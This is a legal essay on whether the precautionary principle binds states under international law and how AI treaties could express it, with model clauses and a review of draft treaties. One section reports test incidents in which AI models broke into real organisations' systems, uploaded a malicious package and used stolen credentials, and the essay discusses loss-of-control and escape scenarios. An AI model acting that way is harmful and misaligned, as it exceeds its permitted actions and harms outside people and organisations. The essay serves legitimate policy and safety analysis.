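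Scholars disagree about when a state breaches the duty. Coco and Dias think a breach happens only once harm occurs, which would make the duty nearly useless against an irreversible disaster. Sulyok argues that states can breach it earlier, but concedes that no court has found a violation of the duty's forward-looking part without material harm. A 2015 ICJ judgment is at least a partial precedent for an earlier breach. The court held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along a border river without first assessing its environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A state that lets a dangerous AI project proceed without any assessment might therefore be in breach before anything goes wrong.

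### Are there plausible indications of risk?

The strongest evidence of AI systems acting dangerously comes from tests that went wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

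In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that it was real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release audits had indicated misbehaviour this severe. But the company found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, and the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

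A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute produced similar behaviour. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

These incidents show that an AI agent can harm outsiders in ways its developer did not intend or predict. A state that hosts such tests can no longer treat that risk as speculative. The incidents are weaker evidence for a catastrophic loss of control, in which people could not stop a system at all.

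Reviewers disagree more about how well anyone can measure the current danger than about the danger itself. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, assessed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and they called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated AI research.

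*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the broadest assessment, came out in February, before Anthropic disclosed these incidents. It drew on more than 100 experts and an advisory panel with members nominated by 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU. As Computer Weekly reported, it found that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to determine when or how they might.

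Taken together, this evidence probably meets the "plausible indications" threshold from the 2011 seabed opinion, because researchers have observed relevant behaviour in systems whose capabilities are growing. A government could still argue that break-ins during tests are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, but that would be a reason to investigate further, which due diligence already requires.

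The "stringent" standard that the ICJ set for climate change is much harder to justify for advanced AI. The court could rely on IPCC reports whose summaries governments approve line by line, but there is no such consensus on loss of control. Much of the evidence is also secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But the seriousness of the possible harm also counts, and no court has yet had to set the standard for a risk that is potentially enormous but poorly understood.

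### A training run and a neighbour's objection

Suppose a company in state A plans to train a model more capable than any existing model. Outside evaluators report a plausible but unproven risk that the model will escape the company's control and attack computer systems abroad. Neighbouring state B asks A to stop the training. Neither state has joined an AI treaty, and the duty to prevent significant harm covers physical damage that software causes.

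If precaution is not a legal rule, A owes B little at this stage. A must act once it knows, or should know, that significant harm is a real prospect, but it may treat the evaluators' report as too uncertain to meet that test. A may still restrict the run. If the model later damages B's power grid, B can argue that the report put A on notice.

If precaution is part of due diligence, as the ICJ's 2025 opinion indicates for the environment, A cannot dismiss the report just because it is unproven. It must have the risk assessed, and should notify and consult B where appropriate. It would probably also have to require safeguards of the kind Coco and Dias propose, such as continued monitoring and a way for operators to take over or shut down the system. A state with its own AI testing institute would have to do more than a state without one. But A does not need B's consent, and it may allow the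 run if the safeguards are reasonable.

If a free-standing duty of precaution covered AI, it would apply even if the danger were confined to A's own territory. Its requirements would depend on its wording. Under Principle 15, A could not cite uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it could refuse a measure for another reason. Trouwborst's version requires "effective and proportional action", so A would have to act to reduce the risk rather than only study it. Even then, B could insist on a halt only if no lesser measure would be effective.

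If precaution reverses the burden of proof, A must withhold permission until the company shows that the run is safe. Druzin and colleagues favour this rule for placing AI products on the market, because developers hold most of the relevant information, but they admit that it lacks sufficient international support. The rule's effect would depend on the standard of proof. A company might be able to show that the risk is low, and METR accepted, with reservations, that Anthropic had done so. But METR's criticism suggests that present methods could not confidently rule out a loss of control, so requiring companies to do that would amount to a moratorium.

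## What difference would its legal status make to an AI treaty?

If precaution were customary law, its status would matter most where an AI treaty is vague or a state has not joined it, and least where the treaty sets a specific limit, because precaution is too general a rule to set numerical limits or establish inspections. For it to matter at all, the customary rule would first have to cover harm from AI as well as harm to the environment.

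### Negotiation and the duty to co-operate

No state has to sign a treaty. But in 2025 the International Court of Justice held that the customary duty to co-operate requires "good faith efforts to arrive at appropriate forms" of collective action on climate change. Governments have some choice in how they do this, but they cannot treat their contribution as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. The court added that this duty and the duty to prevent harm together provide a legal standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose or whether states need new ones.

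Negotiating in good faith requires more than attending the talks. In *North Sea Continental Shelf*, the International Court of Justice said that negotiations are not meaningful when one side insists on its own position without considering any change. A state may still reject every draft for honest reasons.

The customary duty the court described is to co-operate "for the protection of the environment". The court's reasoning began with the UN Charter, which commits members to co-operate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, but the evidence it cited for the customary duty came largely from environmental instruments. It also relied on states' interest in the resources they share, and described the climate system as a resource shared by all of them. A company's AI model is not a shared resource, even if states share the danger from it.

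The court also linked co-operation to prevention because states acting separately may achieve little, a reason that applies better to AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues make a similar argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. They estimated that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

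Even if there are good reasons to extend the customary duty to AI, states would have to co-operate on AI risks as a general practice and accept that the law requires them to. A court could instead derive a broader duty from the Charter, but the ICJ did not do so in 2025.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), calls for urgent agreement but cites no legal duty to negotiate. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. If the duty to co-operate covered AI, Britain could tell both governments that refusing to talk was unlawful. If precaution were a customary rule, they also could not use unsettled science as an excuse. Neither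 rule would determine what they had to agree on.

### Interpretation of vague terms

Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of relevant rules of international law that apply between its parties, including customary rules.

Suppose an AI treaty requires "appropriate measures" against a loss of human control. If customary precaution covered AI, a government could hardly argue that doing nothing was appropriate because experts disagreed. Without the customary rule, a tribunal might still reject that argument based on the treaty's wording and purpose, but the argument would be credible.

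Custom has an advantage over other treaties as an aid to interpretation. In *EC-Biotech*, the WTO panel thought that a rule had to bind every party to the treaty being interpreted, and it declined to take account of the Cartagena Protocol, which the United States had not joined. A customary rule would normally pass that test. But if the United States successfully claimed to be a persistent objector, the rule would not bind every party.

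The International Court of Justice also recalled that interpreters read a treaty within the legal system in force at the time of interpretation. A customary rule that formed in the 2030s could therefore affect an AI treaty signed in 2027. States can prevent this by stating in the treaty that other rules don't apply. If they don't, the court reads overlapping rules as compatible where possible, and lets a specific treaty displace general law only if the two conflict or the parties evidently intended that result.

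Interpretation cannot rewrite a clear provision. If a treaty permits training runs up to a stated size, precaution does not lower the figure.

### States that stay out or withdraw

A treaty binds only the states that join it, while custom can bind the rest as well. On climate change, the International Court of Justice treated the two as separate sources of obligation. Full compliance with the climate treaties suggests, but does not guarantee, that a state is substantially meeting its customary duties. A state outside the treaties may meet those duties by co-operating in an equivalent way. If it does not co-operate in this way, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to custom. This burden concerns the state's own policies, so it does not revive the argument rejected in *Pulp Mills* that a developer must prove its project safe.

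If a customary rule of precaution covered AI, a widely supported treaty could become a benchmark for states outside it. A government that hosted a leading AI company but refused to join would have to show that its own supervision was adequate. Without such a rule, it could answer that it had never agreed to be bound.

The comparison with climate change holds only if most states join the AI treaty. The court could treat conduct under the climate treaties as general practice because nearly every state belongs to the UN's climate convention. Conduct under an AI treaty among a dozen governments would not count as general practice, especially if the states with the most advanced developers stayed out.

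The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would deny non-members AI chips and, as a last resort, authorise members to sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence. Neither measure relies on custom. Refusing to sell chips generally requires no proof that the buyer has broken the law, although trade agreements may limit such refusals. If a non-member had breached a customary duty, the states it injured could also take countermeasures, such as suspending obligations they owed it. Countermeasures may not include armed force, so the draft presents military action as self-defence under the UN Charter. But the Charter refers to an armed attack, and many governments would dispute that a training run qualifies as one. Members could agree among themselves not to call such a strike aggression, but this would not bind the state they bombed.

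Withdrawal raises similar problems. The draft lets a member leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in the Chemical Weapons Convention. During that year the member would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the precedents they found, and that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

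Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty keeps any obligation it has independently of that treaty. If precaution were custom and covered AI, a departing state would still have to investigate plausible risks and take reasonable care, but it would no longer be subject to the treaty's training limits or inspections.

### Enforcement

Even if precaution is customary law, that does not give any court the power to hear a case. The ICJ can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it for disputes in general. The arbitrators in the tuna dispute never ruled on Japan's fishing programme, because they lacked jurisdiction. An AI treaty would therefore need its own procedure for settling disputes, whether or not precaution is customary law.

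That procedure would also have to be fast. The ICJ decided *Pulp Mills* more than two years after the mill started operating. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Unresolved complaints go to an executive council that initially consists of the United States and China. An inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having each country run its own verification effort using its intelligence services.

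Customary law does not set technical limits either. The International Court of Justice confirmed in 2025 that each state decides the content of environmental impact assessments for its own projects. Even if the duty to carry out these assessments applied to AI, a government could choose its own tests and evaluators, as long as it exercised due diligence. A treaty could specify the tests and who sees the results.

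The court said that non-binding standards may help define due diligence. Before the next G20 meeting, the UK's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion. If the duty of prevention covers AI, those standards could become evidence of what a careful government does, even if no treaty adopts them.

### Three model clauses

Take again the company whose planned model might, according to outside evaluators, escape its control. What its home state must do depends heavily on how the treaty expresses precaution. A clause based on the Rio Declaration might read:

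> Where advanced AI threatens serious or irreversible damage, the Parties shall not rely on scientific uncertainty to postpone cost-effective measures against it.

Under the clause, the home state could not reject a safeguard solely because the evaluators lacked proof. It could still reject one as too expensive, or for reasons unrelated to the evidence. The clause does not require it to assess the model, license the company or stop the run. The clause would add almost nothing if precaution were already customary law for AI, and would create a new but weak obligation if it were not.

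The regulations on seabed mining suggest a stronger version:

> Each Party shall apply the precautionary approach to the training and release of advanced AI by developers under its jurisdiction.

This clause gives each state a positive duty. Following the 2011 seabed opinion, a tribunal would probably expect the home state to have laws and a regulator able to respond to plausible signs of danger. The state would have to investigate the evaluators' warning and adopt reasonable safeguards, but it could still allow the training. Drafters should not copy the mining regulations' reference to Principle 15 unchanged, because a government could argue that the reference limits the clause to AI's environmental effects.

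The strictest clause requires proof of safety:

> No Party shall permit a developer to train or release a model above the agreed threshold until the developer has shown the competent authority that the risk of losing control of it is below the agreed level.

The home state would have to prohibit such models by default and run a licensing system. If the evidence remained inconclusive, the company could not proceed. *Pulp Mills* does not rule this out, because states may expressly agree to reverse the burden of proof. Whether precaution is customary law would hardly matter, since the clause itself determines who loses when the evidence is uncertain.

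The idea has been part of the AI treaty debate since 2023, when Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued that developers should provide "affirmative evidence of safety". *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) contrasts this with the approach of Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous and recommends designing tests persuasive enough to justify a pause.

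Safety is difficult to prove at present. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If a treaty required proof of safety before release, evaluators could at least test the finished model. Proof required before training would have to rest on the planned size of the training run, results from earlier models and the security of the developer's facilities, because there would be no model to test yet. But a clause that applied only to release would miss a model that escaped during training or internal use.

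### What the AI treaty texts contain

The Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation, opened a binding framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Ratification was still under way in June 2025, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed that the EU become a party. The Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) reproduce the convention.

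The Council of Europe's AI convention requires its parties to adopt measures that reflect the "severity and probability" of harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. That wording is easier to apply to risks that experts can estimate than to a loss of control over AI, whose probability they dispute. The convention does not mention precaution, set a computing threshold or make developers prove safety. But in its explanatory report, the Council calls for "proactive action in preventing and mitigating" risks, which would help a party that wanted to act early.

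Article 16(4) comes closest to a precautionary ban. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the party need not impose a ban. The provision also covers only uses of AI, whereas the danger from an advanced model may begin in training.

The convention's scope is a larger problem. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A party can either apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*,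 attributes the treaty's scope partly to its origins in the Council of Europe. A customary rule of precaution could make "appropriate measures" more demanding, but it could not extend the treaty to ordinary training runs, which fall under the exclusion for research and development.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty aimed at the most advanced general-purpose models. Auditors would examine models above a computing threshold, along with their developers' information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A treaty on these lines would need to specify what happens when an audit is inconclusive. Development could continue if the institutes had to find the risk unacceptable before pausing it. Requiring their approval first would be more cautious, because the developer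 would have to wait until the doubt was resolved.

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most precautionary of these texts, although its statement of purpose does not use the word. Members must not permit activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce" it. Uncertainty is therefore the stated reason for the ban, which goes further than Principle 15's rule that uncertainty does not excuse delay.

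The draft turns that reason into limits on training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must disclose its code and data and obtain written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, either of whom may refuse. Smaller runs need no approval. An unauthorised run above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its stated purpose. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

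Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training. They therefore use computation as a proxy and set the limit low, because they think setting it too high could be catastrophic.

The Manchester Compact is much less developed and has no treaty text yet. The Prime Minister's Office has announced four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. The announcement does not mention precaution, a burden of proof or a threshold. Any of the three model clauses would fit these aims.

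### Should an AI treaty name precaution?

The best reason to name precaution is that specific rules become outdated. Better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same amount of computation, and a new kind of AI might need far fewer chips. A general duty would still apply to dangers the drafters had not foreseen. Naming precaution would also give tribunals established rulings to draw on, including the "plausible indications" test from the seabed opinion. If many states accepted the clause, it could become evidence that precaution extends beyond the environment.

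But naming precaution in the treaty would also reopen the dispute over what it means. The United States has contested precaution's legal status for two decades, and an effective AI treaty needs American participation. Negotiators could spend months on whether to write "principle" or "approach" without deciding whether any company must stop a training run. A failed attempt could do lasting damage, because opponents would cite the rejected clause as evidence that states do not accept precaution for AI. Borrowing the language of Principle 15 could even weaken a strict treaty, because governments could argue that its obligations apply only where measures are "cost-effective".

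Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over the meaning of words. They cite a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But people also disagree about which number to choose. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals from 2023 and 2024 set their first threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Negotiators have to settle that disagreement before they sign, whereas they can sign a vague principle and go on disagreeing about its meaning for years.

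A numerical threshold also needs regular revision. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. This lets the body act before the evidence is complete but requires it to justify the decision afterward.

The case for specific obligations is stronger, partly because a treaty can require precaution without using the word, as the 2024 ITLOS opinion illustrates. An AI treaty could define the risks it covers to include plausible but unproven ones, prohibit the largest training runs until a regulator approves them, and include a sentence preserving states' existing customary duties. A government that rejects the precautionary principle could sign that text without conceding that the principle is law.
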